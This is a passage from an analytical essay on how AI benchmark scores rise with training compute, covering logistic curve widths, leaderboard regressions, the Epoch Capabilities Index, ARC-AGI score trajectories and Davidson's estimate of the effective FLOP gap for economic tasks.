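| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 82.8% | 53.8% | 2.6% |
| BBH | 70.0% | 55.1% | 0.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | 40.8% | 0.6% |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% | 20.6% | 4.8% |
| MUSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% | 42.0% | 0.5% |
| GPQA | 42.4% | 31.5% | 0.4% |

Four of the curves stayed stable. The MATH Level 5 curve shifted in all three comparisons, with 7.0%, 3.2% and 5.1% of later models scoring above the earlier curve. The IFEval curve shifted mainly in the first comparison, where 8.7% of later models scored above the earlier curve, and had stopped shifting by the last. When the rerun assigned models to periods at random, the difference between the shifting and stable benchmarks largely disappeared, so that difference seems to depend on time.

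The improvement on MATH Level 5 was uneven across compute levels. In the last comparison, most of the later models above the curve fell into two bands of compute. Among the newly evaluated models, the top scores rose mainly at high compute, with little sign of a general rise among smaller models. Such progress makes the curve steeper as well as higher, so the benchmark's width in pretraining compute shrinks over time. A few strong new model families, or training on the test questions, could produce the same pattern.

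The stability of the other four is encouraging, but the periods span less than a year after June 2024 and are only a few months apart, so improvements that take several years to accumulate would hardly show. In contrast, by the third period of an older version of the leaderboard, more compute brought little or no gain in top scores on any benchmark except MMLU. Small models had caught up, either because the tests had become too easy for everyone or because the questions had leaked into training data.

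The first column of the table also shows roughly where the midpoints lie. If guessing scores 0% on MATH Level 5 and about 10% on MMLU-Pro, whose questions mostly have ten options, the normalised scores at 10²⁴ FLOP are 0.54 and 0.51, so both midpoints are slightly below 10²⁴ FLOP. On GPQA, the larger collection from which GPQA Diamond comes, the best models had covered less than a quarter of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. These estimates assume ceilings of 100%. The table gives the values at 10²⁴ FLOP to three digits, but they are less certain than that because the leaderboard has relatively few models that large.

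### Regressions on leading models

Denain's regressions for Epoch AI cover leading developers' models, which reach beyond the leaderboard's range. In these regressions, scores rise by 12 points per OOM of training compute on GPQA Diamond and by 17 on MATH Level 5. If these are the steepest slopes, the widths are about 7 and 6.5 OOMs.

On GPQA Diamond, however, the models above 10²⁴ FLOP are mostly on the flatter, lower half of the curve. DBRX, trained with 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scored 30% (0.07 normalised), and Llama 3.1-405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵, scored 51% (0.35 normalised). Between those scores, a logistic curve rises by an average of only 0.14k per OOM, compared with 0.25k at its midpoint. The observed gain of 12 points per OOM is 0.16 normalised, so k would be about 1.1 and the width about 3.8 OOMs. The same problem affects MATH Level 5. If its gain of 17 points per OOM were an average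 over the entire climb from 10% to 90%, the width would be 0.8/0.17, or 4.7 OOMs.

Errors in the compute estimates also make the widths too large. Many developers no longer publish how much compute they use, so outsiders infer it from hardware, prices or statements about the training data. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Such errors spread the points out horizontally, which makes the fitted line too flat.

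Statisticians call this regression dilution, and its size is easy to estimate. If errors are unrelated to the true values, the fitted slope is the true slope times

1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of the estimates)

GPT-4's interval corresponds to an error with a standard deviation of about 0.22 OOMs. Among eleven models above 10²⁴ FLOP in Epoch AI's data, the compute estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.5 OOMs. If every model's estimate had an error like GPT-4's, the fitted slope would be about 20% too low, and correcting for this as well would reduce GPQA Diamond's width from 3.8 to 3.1 OOMs. The real correction is likely smaller because many open models have much better estimates than GPT-4, but Epoch AI's notes put the uncertainty for GLM-4, a Chinese model, at one OOM in either direction.

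Comparisons between individual models show how much factors other than compute affect scores. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2, released a year later, scored 43% with a sixteenth of the compute. Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B have the same compute estimate but scored 38% and 45%. Part of this 7-point difference may be chance, since the test has only 198 questions. If the full difference is real, it corresponds to 0.6 orders of magnitude of compute at Epoch AI's average rate.

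These regressions describe models up to 2024 and do not extend well to recent ones. A logistic curve with k = 1.1 that passes through Llama 3.1-405B would reach GPT-6 Astra's normalised score of 0.95 at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. OpenAI is unlikely to have used that much. The newer models have probably reached such scores through better methods and longer reasoning before they answer.

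### Forecasts for agents

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested whether compute or release date gives better forecasts. It used 38 models and the same six leaderboard benchmarks as Zhang and colleagues, fitting curves to older models to predict the scores of newer ones. Some methods predicted the benchmark score directly. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either the first principal component from Ruan's approach or a rating based on which chatbot answers people prefer.

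| Method | Typical error from compute (points) | Typical error from release date (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Through chatbot ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |

The errors are for frontier models, those with the best score so far at a given date or amount of compute. There were few of these, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. Release date was still about as good a predictor as compute, or better. It is a proxy for both growing compute and improving training recipes, while a compute estimate reflects only the growth in compute and is a guess for many models.

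Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and chatbot ratings to forecast scores on agent benchmarks, in which a model uses tools such as a command line to complete a task. They predicted that by January 2026 models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with simple tools and 87% with the best available setup. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, six points below the higher forecast. The lower forecast was probably much too pessimistic because it assumed no extra computation at answering time, whereas newer models often reason at length even with simple tools.

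These forecasts estimate when a benchmark will reach a given score, not how many OOMs of compute that takes. Converting years to OOMs requires deciding how much of each year's progress to attribute to compute, a problem that also complicates the regressions.

### What distorts the compute axis

If a factor other than compute raises large models' scores more than small models', the curve looks too steep and the estimated width is too small. A factor that raises small models' scores more has the opposite effect.

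**Newer training recipes** usually make the measured width too small for leading models, because the models with the most compute also tend to be the most recent. If training compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year and better algorithms add the equivalent of another 0.48 OOMs a year (threefold growth), a benchmark that goes from low to near-saturated scores over 4 OOMs of physical compute has taken 6.7 OOMs of effective compute. This bias should be weaker on the open leaderboard, because developers keep releasing new small models as well as large ones and the top curve follows the best model of each size.

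Some training recipes instead make the measured width too large. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI notes that Gemini 1.5 Flash implicitly includes the training compute of Gemini 1.5 Pro, from which Google distilled it. Counting only the small model's own training compute places it too far to the left for its ability, which raises the low end of the curve. Training small models on benchmark questions has a similar effect.

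Developers also train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. By the Chinchilla formula, Llama 3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used twice as much compute as a model with a better balance of size and training text would have needed for the same loss. Llama 3-70B, trained on the same amount of text, was close to the best balance. The two models are 0.94 OOMs apart in actual compute but 1.23 OOMs apart in the minimum compute needed to reach their losses, so a width measured between them in actual compute would be 23% too small. Pimpale and colleagues corrected for this by converting each model's compute to the smallest amount that would achieve its loss.

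Post-training affects average and top scores differently. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the median curve for MATH Level 5 is at 21% and the top curve is at 54%. Suppose the median curve is 0.38 times as high as the top curve throughout. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds 0.38 times as many points to the median, and an analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100% would calculate a width 2.6 times too large. Using the top curve reduces this problem, but that curve will be too steep if developers put more effort into post-training their largest models.

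Zhang and colleagues found that post-training raises scores most on MATH Level 5 and IFEval and much less on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge. Post-training also makes scores rise more consistently with compute. Among official models without post-training, scores fell at 27% to 36% of the steps up in compute, depending on the benchmark, compared with only 5% or 6% for the best post-trained results.

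Pretraining compute excludes the compute used for reinforcement learning. If the models with the most pretraining also receive the most reinforcement learning, their scores rise but their positions on the axis stay the same, so the comparison underestimates the width. Suppose a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining on a large model, but almost none for reinforcement learning on a small one. The two models are then 0.3 OOMs further apart in total compute than the axis shows. The rise in MATH Level 5 scores among high-compute models fits this pattern, though Zhang and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

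Compute spent at answering time can raise scores as much as a large increase in training compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools that Pimpale's team used, and 62% with the best public setup. That is a gain of 1.2 in log-odds, equivalent to 1.2 OOMs of training compute if the slope is 1, though some of the gain came from prompts and tools designed for that benchmark. If two models were 1 OOM apart and only the larger one had the elaborate setup, the slope between them would appear to be 2.2 instead of 1, and the width 2.0 OOMs instead of 4.4. Giving all models the same setup removes most of this bias, unless stronger models make better use of the extra computation.

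Comparing two benchmarks directly avoids the compute axis altogether. Zhang and colleagues plotted scores on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, against those on MATH-500, an easier set, and fitted the line

ln(p / (1 − p)) for AIME = −3.32 + 1.14 × ln(p / (1 − p)) for MATH-500

A line fitted to models' AIME and MATH-500 scores, to look for leaked questions, showed no clear sign that models released after the AIME exam did unusually well. If both scores follow logistic curves in compute with ceilings of 100%, the line also relates the curves' widths and midpoints. AIME's slope is 1.14 times that of MATH-500, so its width is 12% smaller. Models reach 50% on AIME when they score about 95% on MATH-500, which places AIME's midpoint two thirds of a MATH-500 width after MATH-500's own midpoint. If MATH-500 takes 4 orders of magnitude of compute to climb, AIME's midpoint comes about 2.7 orders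 of magnitude later, even though both benchmarks test competition mathematics.

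## Many benchmarks on one capability scale

The line through AIME and MATH-500 scores compares two benchmarks without estimating compute. Ho and colleagues did the same for 38 benchmarks by placing every model and benchmark on a single scale. Their fit directly gives the width of each benchmark's curve and the distance between midpoints in units of capability, but converting those units into orders of magnitude of compute adds considerable uncertainty.

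### How the fit works

The score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and σ is the logistic function. The formula is the usual curve with capability in place of log compute. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, so the midpoint is D. The width is 4.39/α. Examiners use a similar method, item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams. They apply it to single questions, but Ho and colleagues applied it to whole benchmarks because question-by-question results are often unavailable.

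Models scored on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one scale. For example, if an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1, and model A scores 50% on the easy one while model B scores 88%, then B is about two units above A, since ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. On the hard one, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is about two units above B. C is therefore about four units above A, although the two were never scored on the same benchmark, and the hard benchmark's midpoint is about four units above the easy one's. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the fit needs more than one model scored on both benchmarks.

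The 1,324 scores fill about a fifth of the table of 179 models by 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They chose the values of C, D and α that minimise the squared errors plus a small penalty on the parameters. The fit has 253 free parameters, or about one for every five scores.

Scores alone cannot determine the zero of the scale or the size of a unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does halving them all while doubling the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They report that other anchors changed the estimates very little. The ratio of midpoint spread to width doesn't depend on the anchor, because changing the anchor rescales both by the same factor.

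On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. WinoGrande's width is 4.39 units by construction, about four times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

### Is one dimension enough?

A single capability number makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and they mostly do. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 across categories. The fit by Ho and colleagues explained on average 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25.

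The exceptions differ by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different skills. If so, a benchmark's difficulty depends partly on which skills developers prioritise, and its midpoint can move when those priorities change.

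People would rank the difficulty of the benchmarks differently. Models mastered GPQA Diamond before ARC-AGI-2, but most people would find GPQA Diamond far harder, since even skilled non-experts get most of its questions wrong. ARC-AGI-2, which is unrelated to ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, consists of abstract puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a contest built around the test, each task was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

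*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the scale's intervals, like those of IQ, come from modelling assumptions, so a step from 1 to 2 need not be the same amount of progress as a step from 2 to 3. This matters little for ranking models but a lot for converting capability to compute, because a single conversion rate assumes that every unit of capability requires the same number of OOMs.

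### Wrong floors and ceilings shift the midpoints

The formula gives scores from 0% to 100% and does not adjust for guessing. WinoGrande offers two options, so guessing earns 50%, the score that defines zero on the capability scale. Ho and colleagues seem to have used raw scores. Their capability estimate for GPT-4 implies a WinoGrande score of 83%, which is closer to the model's raw score of 87.5% than to its normalised score of 75%.

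With a floor of 50%, the midpoint is a raw score of 75%, which the fitted curve reaches at 1.1 units instead of 0. The width, now measured from raw scores of 55% to 95%, shrinks from 4.4 units to 2.7. On a four-option test, the same correction reduces the width from 4.39/α to 3.24/α and raises the midpoint by 0.51/α. Most of the older, easier benchmarks are multiple choice, while many of the newest ask for an open answer or a finished piece of work. Ignoring guessing therefore makes benchmarks at the easy end of the scale look too easy and exaggerates the spread of midpoints.

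For the hardest benchmarks, the shortage of high scores probably makes the fitted difficulties somewhat too high. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, also had errors, at a rate of 43% in the first version of Tiers 1 to 3, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. In Epoch AI's data for that version, GPT-5 scored about 26%, and models about 11 points lower on Epoch AI's capability index scored about 5%. A logistic curve through those two results has its midpoint at 156 points on the index if the maximum score is 100%, but at 151 if the errors limit it to 57%. The five-point difference is equivalent to four or five months of progress at the frontier.

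### The Epoch Capabilities Index

That index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is a continuously updated version of the same model and now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 AI models. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales scores for guessing and known error rates, and takes each model's best result on each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best one. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the units arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of the original units equals about 24 points.

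The table gives midpoints and slopes for five benchmarks. The values for ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, come from Epoch AI. Those for FrontierMath Tier 4 are derived from *A benchmark is a sensor*, which used Epoch AI's code to match a score of 50% to an ECI of 161.6 and 95% to about 176. The values for the other two benchmarks come from approximate logistic fits to scores Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index. OTIS Mock AIME is a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition.

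| Benchmark | Midpoint (points) | Slope (per point) | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 108 | 0.12 | 36 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 137 | 0.25 | 18 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 145.4 | 0.21 | 21 |
| WeirdML | 145.4 | 0.08 | 55 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 161.6 | 0.20 | 22 |

ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML have the same midpoint, but WeirdML is more than twice as wide. One reason may be that WeirdML's score is the average accuracy of the programs a model writes, so partly successful programs earn credit. The midpoints span 54 points from GSM8K to FrontierMath Tier 4, about two and a half times the median width of 22. If these estimates are right, the full set of 59 benchmarks spans at least as much.

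The GSM8K and AIME curves are probably a little too tidy, because each model's ECI depends partly on its scores on those tests. The figure of two and a half widths is still useful because it doesn't rely on an estimate of compute. On the twelve benchmarks that Krajewski and colleagues studied, the midpoints spanned 7.1 OOMs and the median width was 7.2 OOMs, a ratio of about one. A smaller ratio is to be expected there, because the benchmarks had to be easy enough for small models.

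### From capability units to compute

Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute F by

C = k ln F + b

Ho and colleagues estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe, so that better algorithms, which raise b, would not distort it. The average over three generations of Meta's Llama models is 0.168. The formula uses natural logarithms, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × 2.303, or 0.39 units, and one unit takes 2.6 OOMs. By family, one unit takes 2.2 OOMs for Llama 2, 2.4 for the original LLaMA and 3.6 for Llama 3.1. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but found no strong reason to exclude it. Fitting one line through all models with compute estimates gives 2.0 OOMs per unit, which is probably too low because larger models also tend to have newer recipes.

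The second route relies on a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took about 4 OOMs of effective compute. The two models are 1.05 units apart, so one unit takes 3.8 OOMs, almost 50% more than on the first route.

The estimates from the two routes differ more with the newer ECI values. The models within each of the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families were trained on the same amount of text, so their compute is proportional to their size. Lines through the scores that Epoch AI lists rise by 12.6 points per OOM for Llama 2, 12.2 for the original LLaMA and 8.1 for Llama 3.1. The first route therefore averages 11 points per OOM, or 0.09 OOMs per point. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 23.8 points apart, so the second route gives 0.17 OOMs per point.

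| Quantity | ECI points | OOMs, from the Llama families | OOMs, from GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of OTIS Mock AIME | 18 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Width of ARC-AGI-1 | 21 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Width of FrontierMath Tier 4 | 22 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Width of GSM8K | 36 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Width of WeirdML | 55 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Distance from GSM8K's midpoint to FrontierMath Tier 4's | 54 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

For GSM8K, the controlled runs of Krajewski and colleagues gave a width of 3.6 OOMs, close to the Llama figure. WinoGrande's corrected width of 2.7 units converts to 7 OOMs by the first route and 10 by the second. The controlled runs gave 5.9 OOMs for WinoGrande and the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-4 gave 9.0, so this evidence doesn't favor either route.

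Part of the disagreement comes from the estimate that GPT-5 is 4 OOMs beyond GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-5 2.4 years after GPT-4, so this implies that effective compute grew by about 1.7 OOMs a year. Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by another 6 each year, for a total of 1.4 to 1.5 OOMs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates only 3.5 times a year from algorithms, which would reduce the total to 1.1 to 1.2 OOMs. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* also uses 1.2 OOMs a year. At that pace, GPT-5 would be 2.9 OOMs beyond GPT-4, and one capability unit would take 2.8 OOMs, almost the same as on the Llama route.

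The conversion rate also seems to change along the scale. The ECI rises by 10.8 points per OOM between Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.1-70B, but by only 4.6 between the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models, which is less than the 6 points per OOM implied by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The 90% intervals for the two larger models overlap, so the slowdown could be noise. If it is real, the first route underestimates the compute needed for benchmarks near the frontier, because it rests largely on models weaker than GPT-4.

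A constant number of OOMs per unit doesn't fit the GPT models any better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out roughly halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so if effective compute grew steadily, about 2 of the 4 OOMs should have come by then. But it scored only 0.21 units above GPT-4, and the remaining 0.84 units came in the second half. One unit would then have taken about 10 OOMs in the first half and 2.3 in the second. More likely, effective compute grew faster once developers learned to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first of these appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Training them is an algorithmic gain, but they also use more compute when answering, which effective training compute doesn't include.

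### A check against the calendar

Multiplying the time a benchmark took to climb by the yearly growth of effective compute gives a cruder estimate of its width. ARC-AGI-2 suits this method because scores on it rose from almost nothing to near the maximum in eighteen months. Chollet and colleagues (2025), who created the test, reported 3% for OpenAI's o3 in *ARC-AGI-2*. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, and IntuitionLabs gives 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The last score in the table is ARC Prize's figure, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

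| Model | Date of score | ARC-AGI-2 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3% | 147.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 83.3% | 158.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | – |

Effective compute may have grown by 1.7 OOMs a year, based on the combined growth of training compute and software. It may instead have grown by 2.1 OOMs a year, based on a gain of 0.55 capability units a year at 3.8 OOMs per unit. At these rates, the whole rise took roughly 2.5 to 3 OOMs of effective compute. At Redwood Research's rate of 1.2 OOMs a year, it took 1.8 OOMs.

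The width is defined as the climb from 10% to 90%, which is shorter than the climb from 3% to 95.8%. Interpolating between the scores in log-odds gives dates of around August 2025 for the best models passing 10% and around June 2026 for 90%. At 1.7 to 2.1 OOMs a year, those ten or eleven months come to 1.5 to 1.9 OOMs. That is close to the Llama-based width of ARC-AGI-1 and about half the other estimate.

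Scores on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, rose even faster. The benchmark consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. About five months later, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test setup.

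ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups, whose results ARC Prize reports separately. In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features of the developer's own interface that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to all of a developer's customers but rules out setups made specifically to solve the benchmark.

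In the standard setup, the rise from 0.43% to 62.7% took perhaps 0.7 to 0.9 OOMs of effective compute. If the curve is logistic and the spring tests used the same setup, its width is only 0.5 to 0.6 OOMs. Combining the spring scores with the 99.9% from the adapted setup would give a width of about 0.3 OOMs, half as much, only because the interface changed. Mowshowitz reported that by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in the adapted setup but only 70.3% in the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, so that curve had not yet reached 90%.

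Even these numbers are hard to compare with accuracy on a fixed set of questions. The ARC-AGI-3 score also reflects how few actions a model needs, and it depends strongly on how long the model reasons. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in the standard setup at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. In log-odds, that gain is almost half of the climb from 10% to 90%, and it required no extra training compute.

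### Why targeted work makes a benchmark look narrow

The calendar method assumes that scores on a benchmark rise only because models become more capable in general. That was not true of ARC-AGI-2. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the ECI rose by 2.9 points. If ARC-AGI-2 had the same slope as ARC-AGI-1, that gain would have raised the score from 3% to about 5%, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%. Even a gain of 7.3 points, the largest that the two models' 90% intervals allow, would have raised it to only 13%. ARC-AGI-2 could have a steeper curve than ARC-AGI-1, but even with the larger gain, it would have to be about twice as steep to explain the actual score.

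The 2025 contest for this test drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. The winning system scored 24% at 20 cents a task, whereas o3 had scored 3% earlier that year. Others built systems that had an existing model propose answers and then refine them. By spring 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, the best of these had reached 97.9%, well ahead of any model on its own. Developers can also train their models on similar puzzles, though outsiders rarely know how much they do.

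Such work raises the score without a matching rise in effective compute, which is defined by performance in general. If general progress over some period is worth g OOMs and targeted work is worth another s OOMs on one benchmark, then

apparent width = true width × g / (g + s)

A benchmark with a true width of 4 OOMs seems to be only 1.8 OOMs wide if a year of general progress is worth 1.7 OOMs and targeted work adds the equivalent of 2 more. The distortion is worst when developers ignore a benchmark for years and then suddenly start targeting it. Scores stay near the floor while general capability grows, then catch up within months. Neglect also makes the midpoint look later than it would have with steady attention.

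Ho and colleagues looked for this effect across many benchmarks. They compared models' capabilities on recent benchmarks for which leading developers had publicly reported scores with their capabilities on benchmarks the developers had not reported. Measured capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Targeted work therefore seems to have had little effect on average, though it could still have had large effects on single benchmarks. The narrow widths for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 are better treated as lower limits on how much general progress it takes to go from low to near-saturated scores on them.

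## From benchmarks to economic tasks: the argument and its critics

Davidson's effective FLOP gap is about paid work, but nobody had measured how AI's performance across all paid work rises with training compute. The nearest substitute in 2023 was Finnveden's extrapolations from the GPT-3 benchmarks. Davidson looked at how far apart in training compute the extrapolated curves reach 90%, made three adjustments, and estimated the gap at about 5 orders of magnitude.

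### The derivation

According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the gap between the first and last benchmarks to pass 90% is about 4 orders of magnitude of training compute on Finnveden's linear fits and about 5 on the sigmoid fits. Both figures exclude ANLI, the benchmark on which language models were doing worst, so the gap across the whole set was probably larger.

Both also include text completion, which closely resembles GPT-3's training task. Davidson estimates that the distance is about 4 OOMs without text completion, then lowers this to about 3 to allow for the Chinchilla scaling law. The Chinchilla formula supports a cut of roughly that size. It shortens the 3-OOM stretch between 3 and 6 OOMs beyond GPT-3 to 2.4 OOMs, and the same proportional cut would reduce 4 OOMs to 3.2.

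Finally, Davidson adds 2 OOMs because paid work is more varied than benchmarks. Researchers had chosen the benchmarks partly because they were suitably hard for the models of the day, and all of them were language tasks. This brings the best guess to about 5 OOMs, with "more than 3" as the cautious reading. The added 2 OOMs make up 40% of the total but are not based on any measurement.

Davidson lists reasons to expect large differences between tasks. Some tasks have plenty of demonstrations or human feedback to learn from, while others have very little. Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing one. Some tasks reward memorising a lot of information. Others require a model to work for weeks or months before anyone can judge the result, so each training example takes a lot of time and compute.

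Reducing the gap to account for better scaling laws requires care because the gap is measured in effective compute. If a new algorithm shortens the distance between two tasks, a forecaster can record that as a smaller gap or as faster growth in effective compute, but not both. The Chinchilla correction seems defensible because Davidson allows the experts of 2020 two to five years of experiments before their hypothetical training run, which might have been long enough to find the Chinchilla scaling law. But Davidson also suggests that the gap could shrink further under whatever scaling law developers are using when AI begins to cross it. This would count the same improvement twice if the yearly growth rate also includes it.

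The effect could be substantial. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer of Davidson's work cites an experiment by Droppo and Elibol. Loss fell with an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs, an older type of network, and 0.197 for transformers, the type behind GPT-3. At those rates, a drop in loss that takes 4 OOMs with LSTMs takes only 3.4 OOMs with transformers.

Another comparison in the *Takeoff speeds report* points to a wider gap. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, much of it for reinforcement learning. GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, had 117 million parameters and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 4.3 OOMs less. Davidson reasons that if some jobs require reinforcement learning and others don't, the gap should exceed 4 OOMs, on top of other differences between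 tasks. Davidson's best guess, based on all the evidence about different domains, is 5 OOMs, and he considers 8 plausible.

### Progress within one domain

Davidson also looked at how much performance improves within one domain as compute grows. GPT-3 used about 100 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson assumed that its algorithms were three times as efficient, for a total of 2.5 OOMs. After comparing the two models, Davidson guessed that going from AI that can do a fifth of language tasks to AI that can do all of them would take two more jumps of that size. That makes 5 OOMs, or about 4 after the Chinchilla correction.

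The scaling papers that Davidson had glanced at seemed broadly consistent with this. In them, 2 more OOMs of training compute raised scores on large collections such as BIG-bench and MMLU by 10 to 40%. If these are percentage points, a straight-line climb from 10% to 90% would take 4 to 16 OOMs. That range includes Davidson's estimate but does little to support it over a much larger one.

The figure for Go is much smaller. About 2,800 points on the Elo rating scale separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player, and each doubling of training compute raised the rating of DeepMind's Go program by 300 to 700 points. Crossing the human range therefore takes four to nine doublings, or about 1 to 3 OOMs. Starting from just below professional level, it takes 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs.

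Davidson gave each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | Estimate of the gap (OOMs) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between domains | more than 3, best guess 5 | 4 |
| Progress within a domain | more than 4, best guess 5 | 3 |
| How long a model must work before feedback | more than 5 | 2 |
| Brain size and ability in animals | 3 | 2 |
| Brain size and ability in people | 2 to 3 | 3 |
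| Practical barriers to automating part of a job | smaller, no figure | 4 |

Two other considerations, the compute needed for AI that can do everything (weight 5) and the limits of the best AI in 2022 (weight 3), only restrict where the gap can start and end. The weighted average of the five rows with figures is 4.2 OOMs, counting "more than 5" as 5. Davidson based the overall best guess of 4 OOMs partly on a weighted average from an adjusted version of the table.

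### The reviewer's objections

The reviewer called the problems with this evidence severe and thought some of it addressed the wrong question. AI had already passed the best humans in some domains and barely begun to make progress in others, so the compute that separates a weak Go player from a strong one is a poor guide to how much more compute AI needs for a different kind of work. Using the full human range in Go could overstate the gap, because only the very best players can make a living from the game and the rest of the range matters little economically. It could also understate the gap, because a single domain leaves out the differences between domains, which the gap is supposed to measure.

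Davidson concedes that within-domain results underestimate the gap, especially for Go, but thinks the problem is milder for language models because all cognitive work is not much broader than work with language. The objection is right about the midpoint spread, but within-domain progress still matters when tasks require different levels of reliability from AI, as driving and drafting emails do.

The reviewer found the benchmark evidence compelling but argued that it gives a lower bound. The range of a subset can't exceed the range of the whole, and a handful of language tests is unlikely to include both the easiest and the hardest paid work. The reviewer apparently saw a draft, because the comments quote a summary table with a single figure of about 4 OOMs for this evidence, while the later table has "more than 3" alongside the best guess of 5.

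Strictly speaking, the benchmark range isn't a lower bound on Davidson's gap either. The reviewer defines the gap as the distance from the easiest task to the hardest, but Davidson starts counting when AI can already do 20% of the work, so a set of benchmarks that includes some very easy tasks could span more than Davidson's gap. Some benchmark tasks, such as unscrambling words, also have little or no counterpart in paid work.

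The reviewer also objected to averaging lower bounds. If one line of evidence shows the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another shows it is at least 5, then it is at least 5, and the average of 3.5 contradicts the stronger evidence. The reviewer counts the brain comparisons as lower bounds because they ignore how much more uneven AI's abilities are than people's.

These two criticisms affect the result very differently. Dropping the within-domain row from the table only lowers the weighted average from 4.2 to 4.0 OOMs. Treating every row as a lower bound and taking the largest would give at least 5 OOMs. But that rule leaves out the practical barriers, which lower the estimate and which Davidson weighted as heavily as the differences between domains.

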